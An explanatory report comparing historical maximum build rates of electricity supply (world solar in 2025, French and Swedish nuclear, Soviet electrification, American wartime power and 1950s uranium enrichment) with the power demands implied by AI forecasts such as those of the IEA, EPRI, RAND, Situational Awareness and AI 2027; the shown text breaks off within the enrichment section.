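# Historical maximum build rates of power generation as a bound on AI-era energy growth

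## What a build rate is and how to compare one with another

The build rate of electric power is the amount of new supply that a country, an industry or the world adds in a year. A few episodes were far faster than the rest, including Soviet electrification, the French reactor programme, the American gas turbine boom around 2000 and the present construction of solar power in China. These episodes matter to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because scenarios of rapid AI progress assume that electricity supply can grow fast. In the modest scenarios, data centres need tens of gigawatts of new supply a year, while in the most extreme ones the economy's whole energy supply doubles in a year or less.

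We can check such assumptions against historical build rates, but the rates are easy to compare wrongly because people state them in several units that measure different things. A programme that looks slow in one unit can look like the fastest ever in another.

### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a machine produces or uses energy, and it is measured in watts. Energy is the total produced or used over a period, so power relates to energy as speed relates to distance. *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a generator with a capacity of 1 megawatt (a million watts). It produces 1 megawatt-hour if it runs at full power for one hour, and half a megawatt-hour if it runs at half power. For whole countries, the convenient units are the gigawatt (GW,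 a billion watts, about the size of one large reactor) for power and the terawatt-hour (TWh, a million megawatt-hours) for energy.

The nameplate capacity of a plant is the most power it can produce under rated conditions. The manufacturer sets the figure, and few plants run at it all year. Reactors stop to refuel, the wind drops, the sun sets, and grid operators tell gas plants to stand idle when demand is low. The capacity factor expresses how much of the nameplate a plant really delivers:

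capacity factor = energy produced in a year ÷ (nameplate capacity × 8,760 hours)

Capacity factors varied widely among American plants in 2025. EIA's *Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels* gives 91.1% for nuclear power, 34.4% for hydropower, 33.8% for wind and 24.0% for solar panels. (EIA divides by summer capacity, which differs a little from nameplate.) Solar ranged from 13.1% in December to 31.9% in June and July. North American Clean Energy quotes EIA figures of 48.7% for coal and 58.4% for natural gas. The gas figure probably covers only the efficient plants that run most of the day, because EIA's totals for all gas-fired capacity and output imply a figure nearer 40%.

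Average gigawatts remove these differences by expressing a year's energy as the constant power that would have produced it. A 100-megawatt plant running without a break for 365 days makes 876,000 megawatt-hours, according to EIA's *How much electricity does a power plant generate?*, so one average gigawatt is 8.76 TWh a year. The United States had 1,281 GW of large power plants at the end of 2025, which generated 4,429 TWh that year, according to EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. That is 506 average gigawatts, a little under 40% of capacity.

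Average output doesn't account for when power is delivered. In the United States, 100 GW of solar panels and 26 GW of reactors deliver about the same energy over a year, but only the reactors deliver it at night. Power available on demand is called firm power, and solar and wind provide it only with storage or some other backup.

### World solar in 2025

The largest expansion on record was that of solar power in 2025. The world added 647 GW of solar capacity that year, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the energy think tank Ember. Solar output rose by 636 TWh, to 2,778 TWh. Dividing the increase by 8.76 gives about 73 GW of additional average power, about a ninth of the capacity added.

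Solar accounts for nearly all of the gap. The trade outlet TaiyangNews, citing Ember's data, reports that the world had about 2,900 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2025, which implies an average of roughly 2,600 GW over the year. Those panels generated 2,778 TWh, or 317 GW on average, a capacity factor of about 12%. At that capacity factor, 647 GW of new panels should generate a little under 80 GW on average over a full year of operation.

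The world figure of 12 per cent is half the American one, partly because the two sources measure capacity differently. Panels produce direct current (DC), which a plant converts to alternating current (AC) before it reaches the grid. Ember counts the world's additions by the DC rating of the panels, whereas EIA uses the AC rating at the grid connection. The DC rating is typically 1.2 to 1.3 times the AC rating. The rest of the gap comes from rooftop systems, which perform worse than large plants, and from less sunny sites.

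The choice between DC and AC capacity alone can change a national record by about a quarter. PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* puts India's new solar capacity for the year at 49 GW DC, or 37.7 GW AC. Worldwide, Ember counted 647 GW of new solar, while the Energy Institute, an industry body, counted 511 GW, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The ratio between the two global figures is 1.27, close to India's DC-to-AC ratio of 1.30, so both may well cover much the same panels.

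Timing explains most of the remaining gap between just under 80 average gigawatts and 73. A panel that started up in October 2025 added only three months of output to that year's total, while panels that had run for only part of 2024 ran for all of 2025. If installation proceeds evenly, the rise in output between two calendar years reflects half of each year's additions, here half of 582 GW and half of 647 GW. Weather and errors in the estimates make the figure less exact. Because of this delay, solar output would still have risen in 2026 if all solar construction had stopped on the last day of 2025.

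Annual output growth lags further behind new capacity when construction accelerates. The amount of wind capacity added rose 47% in 2025, from 113 to 167 GW, but wind output grew only slightly more than the year before, by 205 TWh compared with 190 TWh. Ember estimates that the wind and solar plants built in 2025 can together generate 1,046 TWh in a full year, while combined wind and solar output rose by 841 TWh in 2025.

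Published figures often confuse power with energy, so it helps to check the unit first when reading a build rate in the news. Zawya (2026) reported that China had added "336 terawatt hours (TWh) of solar capacity", but that figure was the rise in output. The added capacity was 378 GW. EIA's introduction to the subject describes the watt as a measure of energy, and also gives American solar capacity as 151 MW instead of 151 GW.

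### Four measures and the questions they answer

The same year of solar construction gives four different build rates. The last line of the table assumes a world population of about 8.2 billion.

| Measure | World solar, 2025 | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added | 647 GW | How much equipment did factories make and crews install? |
| Delivered energy added | 636 TWh, or 73 average GW | How much more demand can the supply meet? |
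| Percentage growth | 30% | How soon does the total double at this pace? |
| Growth per person | about 78 kWh | How large was the effort for the size of the society? |

Capacity is the right measure of an industry's output, since factories ship panels and turbines, not terawatt-hours. But it is misleading for comparing technologies, because at American capacity factors a gigawatt of reactors generates nearly four times as much electricity as a gigawatt of solar panels.

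Delivered energy corrects for that but can change without any construction. The largest one-year increase for any source is still coal's 719 TWh in 2021, which Ember attributes to the rebound in demand after the pandemic, when existing plants ran more. Hydropower output varies with rainfall. In 2025 it rose by 45 TWh in China and fell by 43 TWh in the European Union.

Percentage growth favours sources that start small. Solar grew by 30% in 2025, wind by 8.2% and nuclear power by 1.3%, but 30% growth from solar's 2015 output would have added only 77 TWh. Growth per person favours small countries. Lithuania, Finland and Estonia led pv magazine's ranking of countries by new watts of solar and wind per person per year for 2022 to 2024, but they contribute little to the world total.

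### Doubling times

Scenarios of explosive growth usually speak of doubling times. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles in

T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates, 70 divided by the percentage comes close: 7% a year means about ten years. World electricity demand, which grew by 2.8% in 2025, would take 25 years to double at that pace. Solar output grew by an average of 27% a year over the past decade, for which the formula gives 2.9 years, and the record agrees, with 1,333 TWh in 2022 and 2,778 TWh in 2025. Read the other way, a doubling every two years needs growth of 41% a year, and a doubling every year needs 100%.

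The formula holds only if the percentage growth rate stays constant, which requires yearly additions to double as often as the total. If the world kept adding 636 TWh of solar output every year, growth would fall from 30% to 23% the next year and 19% the year after, and the next doubling would take more than four years. Solar installations in 2025 were only 11% larger than in 2024. If they keep growing at 11%, growth in total solar output will also fall towards 11%, which corresponds to a doubling time of between six and seven years. When additions grow much more slowly than the total, it is an early sign that exponential growth is slowing.

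### Gross and net additions

Gross additions are all the capacity completed in a year. Net additions are gross additions minus the capacity of plants that close. The two are still close for solar power, because most panels are young, but they now differ widely for nuclear power. The world completed 5.521 GW of reactors in 2020 and closed 5.165 GW, for a net gain of 0.356 GW, according to Lovins (2022), in *US nuclear power*. Amory Lovins is a co-founder of the Rocky Mountain Institute (RMI), an American energy research group, and a long-standing critic of nuclear power. He divided the 278.3 GW of renewable capacity added that year by the net nuclear figure and got a ratio of 782 to 1. With gross nuclear additions, the ratio is about 50 to 1.

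Net additions are the right figure for how much the supply grew, and gross additions for how much the industry could build. World nuclear capacity has barely grown since the 1990s, as *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (2025) points out, though builders kept connecting new reactors. Someone who looked only at net growth would wrongly conclude that the industry had almost stopped building.

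Replacement also limits how large a fleet a constant build rate can sustain. If an industry builds B gigawatts a year and each plant lasts L years, the fleet stops growing at B × L gigawatts, because all new construction then replaces retiring plants. A renewable energy specialist at Pinsent Masons puts the life of large solar plants at 40 to 60 years. With a 40-year life, building solar at the 2025 rate would eventually sustain about 26,000 GW, nine times the present fleet.

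### A dispute that turned on the measure

*China-U.S. cooperation to advance nuclear power* (Cao, Cohen and colleagues, *Science*, 2016) states that low-carbon power had historically grown fastest when nations scaled up nuclear programmes. Its chart ranked programmes by the electricity they added per person per year, and nuclear construction in Sweden and France in the 1970s and 1980s ranked far above any country's wind or solar.

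Lovins, Palazzi and colleagues called this a myth in *Relative deployment rates of renewable and nuclear power* (2018). They wrote that growth per person was "perhaps useful for comparing countries but not technologies". They also accused Cao's team of selecting favourable countries and data, and of leaving out the years a country needs to set up its nuclear institutions. Measured in total output, renewables were adding electricity faster than nuclear power ever had. Lovins told Greentech Media that dividing by population made China appear to lag behind everybody else. He also had a better argument, which was that Cao's own data supported his side within China alone, where the population is the same for every technology.

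Staffan Qvist, an energy consultant, replied that comparing China's 1.4 billion people with France's 67 million requires some adjustment for size. He called the 17-year study period of Lovins's team arbitrary because it coincided with fast growth in renewables and a weak period for nuclear power. He also found that the team had forgotten to divide a decade's output by ten in one comparison of countries, which made some results ten times too large. Palazzi admitted the error to Greentech Media and said the main findings stood.

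Qvist's own earlier work shows that the choice of period matters as much as he said. In *Potential for Worldwide Displacement of Fossil-Fuel Electricity by Nuclear Energy*, Qvist and Brook (2015) measured Sweden's programme of twelve reactors over eight different spans. From the start of research to the last grid connection, the programme added an average of 323 kWh per person each year. Counting only from the first connection raises the average to 537 kWh, and the best single year reached 1,326 kWh. They calculated that replacing all the world's fossil-fuelled electricity at these rates would take between 1.6 years, using the best year scaled by population, and 19.2 years, using the longest span scaled by economic output.

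Cao's chart had this weakness because it used averages from 2004 to 2014 for solar and wind, when solar power had hardly begun. Hannah Ritchie, a data researcher, later redrew it with newer figures in Sustainability by Numbers' *Can solar and wind ever match the rollout rates of nuclear power*. Over the decade to 2023, solar and wind in several countries grew faster per person than nuclear power had in the United States, Germany or South Korea. Denmark, for example, added 178 kWh per person in a typical year. Over the last five of those years, some countries added more than 300 kWh per person a year, though nuclear power in France and Sweden had still grown faster.

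Ritchie found the opposite for the world as a whole. Solar and wind had each overtaken the nuclear build rates of the 1980s, and she expected solar to soon pass nuclear power's record of 40 kWh per person added in a year. Solar has since passed it, and the 636 TWh added in 2025 was nearly twice that record per person.

Cao's team were right that nuclear power holds the national records for growth per person, and Lovins's team were right that such records do not rank technologies by how much they add to world supply. Growth per person is a fair guide to how fast one country can build. China's new solar and wind output in 2025 came to about 340 kWh per person, roughly half of what Sweden averaged from 1975 to 1986, although China added far more electricity in total. Scaling a small country's record up to the world is riskier, because a small country can buy steel, transformers and engineering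 from other countries, while the world as a whole has no outside supplier.

### Three meanings of "bound"

People who cite a historical build rate as a bound on future growth may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

Statistics show the fastest build rate anyone has achieved, once the measure and the period are fixed. A record proves that a rate is possible, at least in similar circumstances, but not that a higher rate is impossible. World solar output rose by a record 479 TWh in 2024, and that record lasted one year. Build rates also depend on how much power people want, so the record-holders were not necessarily building as fast as they could. Qvist and Brook explain that Sweden built reactors to save oil and to spare four rivers from dams, with no climate emergency in mind. Sustainability by Numbers adds that the nuclear boom came when electricity demand was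 rising rapidly, whereas many rich countries have lately built mainly to replace older plants.

A maximum build rate can also mean the fastest rate that present industry could achieve, with today's factories, designs and trained workers, if customers bought everything it could make. This has to be estimated from how much each supplier could produce and which one would reach its limit first. The estimate can be higher than the historical record if factories are partly idle, or lower if the workforce that set the record has retired. *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* notes concern about such a shortage of nuclear skills. Qvist and Brook extrapolated from the historical record to what industry could achieve when they estimated that the world could replace its fossil-fuelled electricity with nuclear power in 25 to 34 years. They acknowledged that this would need more steel-forging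 presses for reactor vessels and more capacity at every stage of fuel supply, so their figure assumes that those industries would grow fast enough to keep up.

The last kind of limit is physical, and it holds for any builder, however many workers or machines it has. For example, if a growing energy system powers its own construction, each new plant must generate as much energy as was used to build it before it can add to further growth. The time this takes is the plant's energy payback time. This limit is partly technological, because a solar panel that takes less energy to make has a shorter payback time. A strictly physical bound would have to assume the best design that physics allows, which engineers do not yet know.

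## How much new power AI scenarios require

Forecasts about AI and energy fall into two groups that imply very different build rates. Most estimate how much electricity data centres will use by about 2030, which is a small part of world supply even in the highest forecasts. A few scenarios involve much faster growth, in which robots build factories and more robots, the physical economy multiplies within years, and energy supply has to multiply with it.

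### How much power AI uses now

AI chips and their supporting equipment would have drawn about 30 GW at the end of 2025 if every chip had run at full load at once, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. That is close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch counted the chips that the five largest makers had sold, multiplied each type by its rated power, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. Like nameplate capacity, the estimate is a maximum, and it includes any chips that had been sold but not yet installed in a data centre.

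Actual consumption is lower. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW. It expects AI-focused data centres to triple their use by 2030. Under its projections, they would then use about as much as all other data centres combined, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. These figures imply that AI-focused centres used roughly 160 TWh in 2025, an average of 18 GW.

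That agrees fairly well with Epoch's 30 GW, since capacity was lower for most of the year. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, assumes that AI equipment draws 70% of its capacity on average. At that rate, 30 GW of capacity draws an average of 21 GW, about 0.6% of the world's electricity.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, put AI's power use in mid-2026 at "tens of gigawatts" and wrote that data centres' power needs had been roughly doubling every year. If that pace held, capacity passed 40 GW in the middle of 2026 and will be near 60 GW at the end of the year, and AI's average draw over 2026 would be about 30 GW. The research firm Gartner's estimate is lower. It expects data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026, with 31% of that going to AI servers, according to IANS's *Data center electricity demand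 to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026), which is an average of 20 GW for AI.

### Forecasts for 2030

The IEA expects all data centres to consume 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity. Their consumption would grow by 14% a year, adding 11 average GW each year. The IEA thinks shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections have made much faster growth before 2030 less likely, though it sees room for faster growth afterwards. Other forecasts from 2026 are higher. Gartner expects over 1,200 TWh in 2030, which means adding 17 average GW a year. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) projects that consumption will almost quadruple to 2,354 TWh by 2035, adding about 20 average GW a year.

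EPRI and Epoch AI looked at AI alone. They started from 10 GW of capacity in 2025, half of it in the United States, and concluded that the total could pass 100 GW by 2030. One of their several estimates uses the computing power of installed Nvidia chips, which grows 2.3-fold a year. The power needed per unit of computing falls by a factor of about 1.4 a year, so the total power requirement grows by a factor of 2.3 ÷ 1.4, or 1.64, a year and reaches 120 GW by 2030.

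Investment plans provide another estimate. The $371 billion that the large cloud companies planned to invest in 2025 could pay for roughly 10 GW of AI capacity. Chip performance per dollar improves about as fast as performance per watt, so each dollar invested should keep adding about the same amount of power demand. If investment grows by 40% a year, capacity reaches 100 GW in 2030. If it grows by only 5%, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, capacity still reaches 60 GW. AI would therefore keep adding about 10 GW a year even if investment growth slowed sharply, and only a fall in spending would reduce that.

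RAND, an American policy research organisation, made the highest of the well-known forecasts by extrapolating the growth of chip supply. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives RAND's results as 68 GW in 2027 and up to 327 GW in 2030. Between those years AI would add an average of 86 GW of capacity a year, or 60 average GW at 70% utilisation. Growth would be steepest in the last year, which alone would add about 130 GW of capacity, or 90 average GW, nearly as much as the growth in all the world's electricity demand in 2025.

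Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that the American AI industry will need at least 50 GW by 2028. The company expected to need a 5 GW data centre for a single training run that year. If a handful of American companies trained models at the same scale, training would take 20 to 25 GW, and running the models for users would take at least as much again. If the United States had half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, which would be about 15 GW for the United States, reaching 50 GW three years later would mean adding nearly 12 GW a year. That is 8 average GW, or 1.6% of what American power plants now generate.

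OpenAI has asked for much more. Its chief global affairs officer urged the White House to set a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year (Lehane 2025). The target covers ordinary demand growth and the replacement of retiring plants as well as AI, so it is a gross build rate for the whole country. It equals about 8% of existing American capacity. At the average capacity factor of American plants, 100 GW of capacity would deliver about 40 GW on average, compared with 24 GW if it were all solar and 91 GW if it were all nuclear. According to Lehane, the United States added 51 GW of capacity in 2024 and China added 429 GW.

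### Why the forecasts differ

The forecasts differ partly because they cover different things. The IEA and Gartner count every data centre, including those that store files and run websites. EPRI, RAND and Anthropic count only AI, which grows several times faster from a smaller base.

Confusion between capacity and consumption accounts for more of it. Gartner forecasts 290 GW of data centre capacity in 2030 and consumption of 1,200 TWh that year, an average of 137 GW. Its data centres therefore run at a little under half of their capacity, because operators build for peak load and fill new halls gradually. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes a high-growth scenario in which over 80 GW of new American data centres use well over 400 TWh a year, which implies at least 57%. EPRI's figure for AI is 70%. Nobody outside the companies knows the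 true figure well, and the choice of figure can change the energy use calculated from a given capacity by nearly half.

The starting point matters as much as the growth rate. RAND assumed that chip production could grow by about 70% a year and arrived at 327 GW in 2030. EPRI applied the same rate but got only 140 GW, because it started from 10 GW and allowed five years of growth, whereas RAND had AI capacity already reaching 21 GW during 2025. Epoch AI later counted 30 GW at the end of 2025, more than either, although it also allowed more for cooling and other equipment. From 30 GW, reaching EPRI's headline figure of 100 GW by the end of 2030 would take growth of only 27% a year, so that figure now looks cautious. Reaching RAND's 327 GW would take 61% a year. If capacity kept doubling every year, it would reach 960 GW, far more than any of these forecasts, so all of them assume that the recent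 pace will slow.

Forecasts also rest on different evidence. RAND based its forecast on how many chips factories could make. Grid operators and utilities mostly add up the projects developers have told them about, and developers often apply in several places for one data centre. London Economics International (2025), a consultancy, checked these lists against chip supply and concluded that developers were requesting more connections than they planned to use. If American grid operators' forecasts were right, the United States would need 90% of all the chips the world adds between 2025 and 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. If it received half of them, a little over half of the forecast growth could happen. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which has voiced concerns about data centres, commissioned the London Economics study, and the result depends on how fast chip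 output grows. But checking forecasts against chip supply is sound, since a data centre without chips uses hardly any power.

A correct forecast of power demand does not show how much capacity will be built. In modelling by Rhodium Group, a research firm, higher data-centre demand in the United States barely changes how much capacity builders add by 2030, because backlogs for turbines and grid connections limit construction. Instead, existing gas and coal plants run for more hours and supply 55 to 85% of the extra electricity. This spare capacity can cover the first years of AI growth, but it runs out once the plants are fully used.

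### Power in Situational Awareness and AI 2027

*Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, projects how much power AI would need if it keeps advancing rapidly. The largest training cluster would need about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, the last equal to more than a fifth of American electricity production. AI as a whole would need power equal to about 5% of American production in 2026, 20% in 2028 and 100% in 2030. Aschenbrenner uses these percentages to show scale, and some of the data centres could be built abroad.

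American plants generate about 500 average GW, so his path adds 400 average GW between 2028 and 2030, or 200 a year. That yearly addition is twice the growth in world electricity demand in 2025 and more than three times the average yearly addition in RAND's extrapolation.

His figure for 2026 has held up well. Five per cent of American production is 25 average GW, and the estimates of AI's actual use in 2026 run from 20 to 30. The path for the largest cluster looks too steep, because a tenfold increase every two years means growing 3.2-fold a year. EPRI and Epoch AI estimated the growth from its causes. The computation in the largest training runs grows about 4.2-fold a year, but hardware needs a quarter to a third less power per unit of work each year by their reckoning of efficiency gains, and longer runs spread the work over more time:

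growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

With efficiency improving by 33 to 52% a year and runs lengthening by 10 to 20%, the power needed for the largest run would grow about 2.6-fold a year, reaching 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Later measurements are closer to this estimate. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Starting from 300 MW in mid-2025, the size of the xAI data centre in Memphis, that rate would lead to a site of about 20 GW in mid-2030, a fifth of what Aschenbrenner projected.

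*AI 2027* (2025), by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent. In late 2025, the fictional leading company has 2 GW of data centres. The accompanying compute forecast projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2027. If efficiency improves by the same 1.4-fold a year, power use grows by about 60% a year. Applying that efficiency gain to EPRI's figure of 1,500 watts per H100 in early 2025 gives roughly 55 GW at the end of 2027, which is less than RAND's 68 GW. The AI that transforms the world in this story therefore runs on an amount of electricity that mainstream forecasters also expect.

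The energy requirement changes once robots start to build factories. In one of the story's two endings, superintelligent systems convert existing plants and produce a million robots a month. The story argues that because a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, a fully robotic economy might also reproduce itself in under a year while raw materials last. It doesn't give a figure for the electricity this would take, so the amount has to be inferred.

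The robots themselves need little power. If each draws a kilowatt on average, a year's production of twelve million robots adds 12 GW of average demand, about as much as the IEA expects data centres to add. The robots' work of mining ore, smelting metal and running machinery requires more. If the robotic economy doubles every year and uses the same energy per unit of output, its energy use also doubles every year.

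### Doubling the whole supply in a year

World electricity demand grew by 849 TWh (97 average GW) in 2025, to 31,779 TWh (3,628 average GW). Doubling it in one year would require another 31,779 TWh, about 37 times the growth of 2025. The table compares this with the other claims, converting AI capacity to average gigawatts at 70%. For the doublings, it shows only the first year, since the additions grow with the total.

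| Claim | Average GW added per year | Yearly growth of the demand concerned | Addition as a share of existing electricity supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, all data centres, 2025–2030 | 11 | 14% | 0.3% of world |
| Gartner, all data centres, 2025–2030 | 17 | 22% | 0.5% of world |
| EPRI, AI, 2025–2030 | 13 | 58% | 0.3% of world |
| RAND, AI, 2027–2030 | 60 | 69% | 1.7% of world |
| Anthropic, American AI, 2025–2028 | 8 | 49% | 1.6% of US |
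| Lehane, all new American plants | 40 | 8% | 8% of US |
| *Situational Awareness*, AI, 2028–2030 | 200 | 124% | 6% of world |
| World electricity doubles in ten years | 260 | 7% | 7% of world |
| World electricity doubles in five years | 540 | 15% | 15% of world |
| World electricity doubles in one year | 3,628 | 100% | 100% of world |

Doubling the world's electricity supply in one year would take about 30,000 GW of new solar panels, assuming the world's average solar capacity factor of 12%. That is 47 times the solar capacity installed in 2025 and ten times the total now in place. Using nuclear power instead would take about 4,000 large reactors. For comparison, the IEA expects world electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*.

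Electricity is also only part of the energy supply, since most vehicles, furnaces and boilers burn fuel directly. The IEA equates 13 exajoules with 3% of the world's final energy consumption, which implies a total of roughly 430 exajoules, or nearly 14,000 average GW. Doubling that total in a year would therefore mean adding almost four times as much supply as doubling electricity alone. A fully electric economy would need less energy, because electric motors and heat pumps waste less than engines and boilers.

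Whether rapid economic growth needs so much energy depends on what grows. The IEA modelled the effect of AI on productivity and found that the extra growth would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4% in 2035. It expects the gains to go mainly to knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where additional output takes little energy. This approach is reasonable for AI that does office work but a poor guide to the robotic economy of *AI 2027*, which grows by building factories, machines and mines. Better designs could reduce the energy each machine needs, but if that economy doubled every year, a one-off halving of energy per machine would offset only one year of growth.

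A fast-growing robotic economy would also start small. Suppose it begins with 1% of the world's electricity, 36 average GW, and doubles every year. In its first year it needs another 36 average GW, and in its second another 73, which is what solar power added in 2025. In the third year it needs another 145, more than the growth in all the world's electricity demand in 2025. In the seventh year it needs over 2,300 more, which brings its total use above the whole world's today.

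## State-directed power building: Soviet electrification, the Second World War and uranium enrichment

No country has doubled its electricity supply every year for long. But in emergencies, some governments have taken charge of building power plants, with authority over materials, workers and land that no utility has. The Soviet Union did this from the 1920s, and the United States did it in the Second World War and again in the early 1950s, when it wanted far more enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Their results help test whether political priority can make supply grow faster than markets do.

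### The GOELRO plan and Soviet growth to 1940

In February 1920 the Soviet government set up a commission, known by its Russian acronym GOELRO, to plan the country's electrification. Ten months later the commission presented a plan of more than five hundred pages to the Congress of Soviets, as von Geldern recounts in *Electrification of the Countryside*. The plan, also called GOELRO, proposed thirty regional power stations and a yearly output of 8.8 TWh within ten to fifteen years.

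Before the revolution, Russia had 1 GW of capacity and generated 2 TWh a year, according to a Soviet lecture translated by the CIA. American plants now generate that much in about four hours. War and civil war then cut output to roughly 0.5 TWh in 1920, so much of the early growth came from restarting old plants. The capacity of public power stations rose only from 394 MW in 1917 to 734 MW in 1926–27, according to the Soviet Union Information Bureau. By then, total output, including that of factories' own plants, had reached 4.1 TWh.

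Growth accelerated with the first Five-Year Plan in 1928. Official Soviet statistics put output at 5 TWh that year, 13.5 TWh in 1932 and about 48 TWh in 1940. Output passed the GOELRO target in 1931, but *Манифест о намерениях (К 100-летию плана ГОЭЛРО)*, a Russian centenary study, gives three reasons why it is hard to say whether the plan succeeded on its own terms. Work began only in December 1921, planners kept revising the plan through the 1920s, and they counted power stations begun before 1920. The Volkhov hydroelectric station near Leningrad, for example, opened as a GOELRO project in 1926, although construction had begun in 1918.

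The growth rate of Soviet electricity output depends heavily on the starting year. Output grew by 26% a year from its low point in 1920 to 1940, but by only 12 to 13% a year if measured from the pre-war level of 1913. The period from 1928 to 1940 is a fairer test because the recovery was over by 1928. Output grew by 21% a year in that period, doubling in under four years. The amounts were still small. Annual output rose by 43 TWh over the twelve years, equivalent to adding an average of 0.4 GW of continuous generation each year.

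The United States had gone through the same range of output a generation earlier, mostly with private money. Americans used 6 TWh in 1902, 44 TWh in 1917 and 57 TWh in 1920, according to the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*. The United States therefore took about sixteen years to grow from 6 to 48 TWh, compared with about eleven for the Soviet Union.

State direction does not fully explain the growth in those five years, because Soviet planners could also buy machines that American and European manufacturers had spent decades developing. American companies supplied the turbines and most of the generators for the Dnieper dam, the showpiece of the period, which took five years to build and first produced power in 1932. The state also used forced labour, notably on the Volga dams at Uglich and Rybinsk, although these started up too late to affect the figures. The Soviet Union also used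 its plants much more intensively. Capacity grew about elevenfold from its pre-revolutionary level, to 11 GW in 1940, while output grew 24-fold, as the capacity factor rose from 23% to about 49%.

### American power in the Second World War

American electricity use rose from 163 TWh in 1939 to 284 TWh in 1944 by the Census Bureau's count, or 11.7% a year. The largest yearly increase was 35 TWh in 1943, an average of 4 GW over the year. The War Production Board, which directed the American war economy, gives only 231 TWh for 1944 in *War Production in 1944* (1945), probably because it left out factories' own power plants.

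New power stations account for only about half of the growth in electricity use. Generating capacity rose from about 51 GW in 1940 to 63 GW in 1945 (23%), while electricity use was 56% higher in 1944 than in 1940. The rest of the growth came from running plants for more hours. Utilities had ample spare capacity at first. In 1941 their peak load rose by about 3.2 GW and they installed only 2.5 GW, but they still had more than 9 GW in reserve.

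Utilities ran their machines harder during the war, and maintenance suffered. They normally made repairs in summer, when demand fell, but the summer dip disappeared. In 1944 the War Production Board authorised more plants, to start up in 1945 and 1946, mainly so that utilities could repair overloaded equipment.

Capacity grew by about 2.4 GW a year between 1940 and 1945, compared with a net 1.3 GW in 1939 (*1939 A Record Breaking Year in Electricity*). The government could probably have added capacity faster, but power stations competed with weapons for turbines, steel and copper. In 1941, utilities fell 600 MW short of their plans, partly because turbine makers were busy with other orders. In April 1942 the Board prohibited unauthorised construction that used materials or equipment needed for the war (*Halt Called on Non-Essential Construction*, 1942). The Board also got utilities in southern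 California to run their systems as one, so they could postpone 715 MW of new plants without cutting off war factories.

In 1944 American factories made ship turbines with a combined 18 million horsepower (13 GW), more than the country added to its entire generating capacity between 1940 and 1945. Ship turbines are smaller than power station turbines and the two are not interchangeable, but both need large forgings, steel castings and heat-resistant blades. The wartime build rate for power stations was low for an economy with that much heavy industry, and it is a poor guide to what the same industry could have done if electricity had been the priority.

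Federal dams supplied less wartime power than their fame suggests. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams and sold their power, says it had twelve hydroelectric projects and a steam plant under way in early 1942 and employed 28,000 people on engineering and construction. According to Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, TVA's capacity grew from 1,493 MW in November 1942 to 2,507 MW in August 1945. That is 21% a year, but the final figure was only 4% of American capacity. The Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams on the Columbia River had about 1.3 GW between them by 1944. Work on both had begun in 1933, and Grand Coulee took eight years to produce its first power. The war effort mainly added generators to dams that the government had started during the Depression.

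*Electrical Power*, an account of wartime production, notes that Americans never had to ration electricity itself. However, meters, small transformers and copper wire were so scarce in 1944 that the Board decided who could have a new electric service. The Board also kept the country on daylight saving time all year, under the name "war time", and estimated that returning to standard time would require another gigawatt of capacity and a million more tons of coal a year. Cuts in aluminium production also helped. Making a ton of aluminium took 20,000 kWh, so each 100,000-ton cut in annual output freed 2 TWh a year.

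### The enrichment plants of the 1950s

Uranium enrichment is the closest precedent for AI data centres, because one new kind of customer took a large share of a country's electricity within a few years. The American plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors pushed a uranium gas through porous barriers. Slightly more of the lighter isotope, uranium-235, passed through at each stage, so the gas had to go through thousands of stages. The compressors ran day and night, and electricity made up 85 to 90% of a plant's operating costs, according to History Associates' *History of the Production Complex* (1987).

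The first enrichment complex, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, used about 0.9% of American electricity at its peak in August 1945, according to Reed's check of monthly records. Kenneth Nichols, an army engineer who helped run the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote that it had used a seventh, an exaggeration that has persisted. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of TVA's capacity, which was about an eighth.

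The large increase came after the Korean War began in June 1950. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, expanded Oak Ridge and built two more complexes, at Paducah in Kentucky and near Portsmouth in Ohio. Electricity use in the Census Bureau's category for nuclear energy, which also covers the reactors that made plutonium, rose from 3.8 TWh in 1950 to 14.7 TWh in 1953, 50.1 TWh in 1955 and 60.7 TWh in 1956. Use grew by an average of 59% a year over the six years. Its share of national electricity rose from 1% to a peak of 8.8%.

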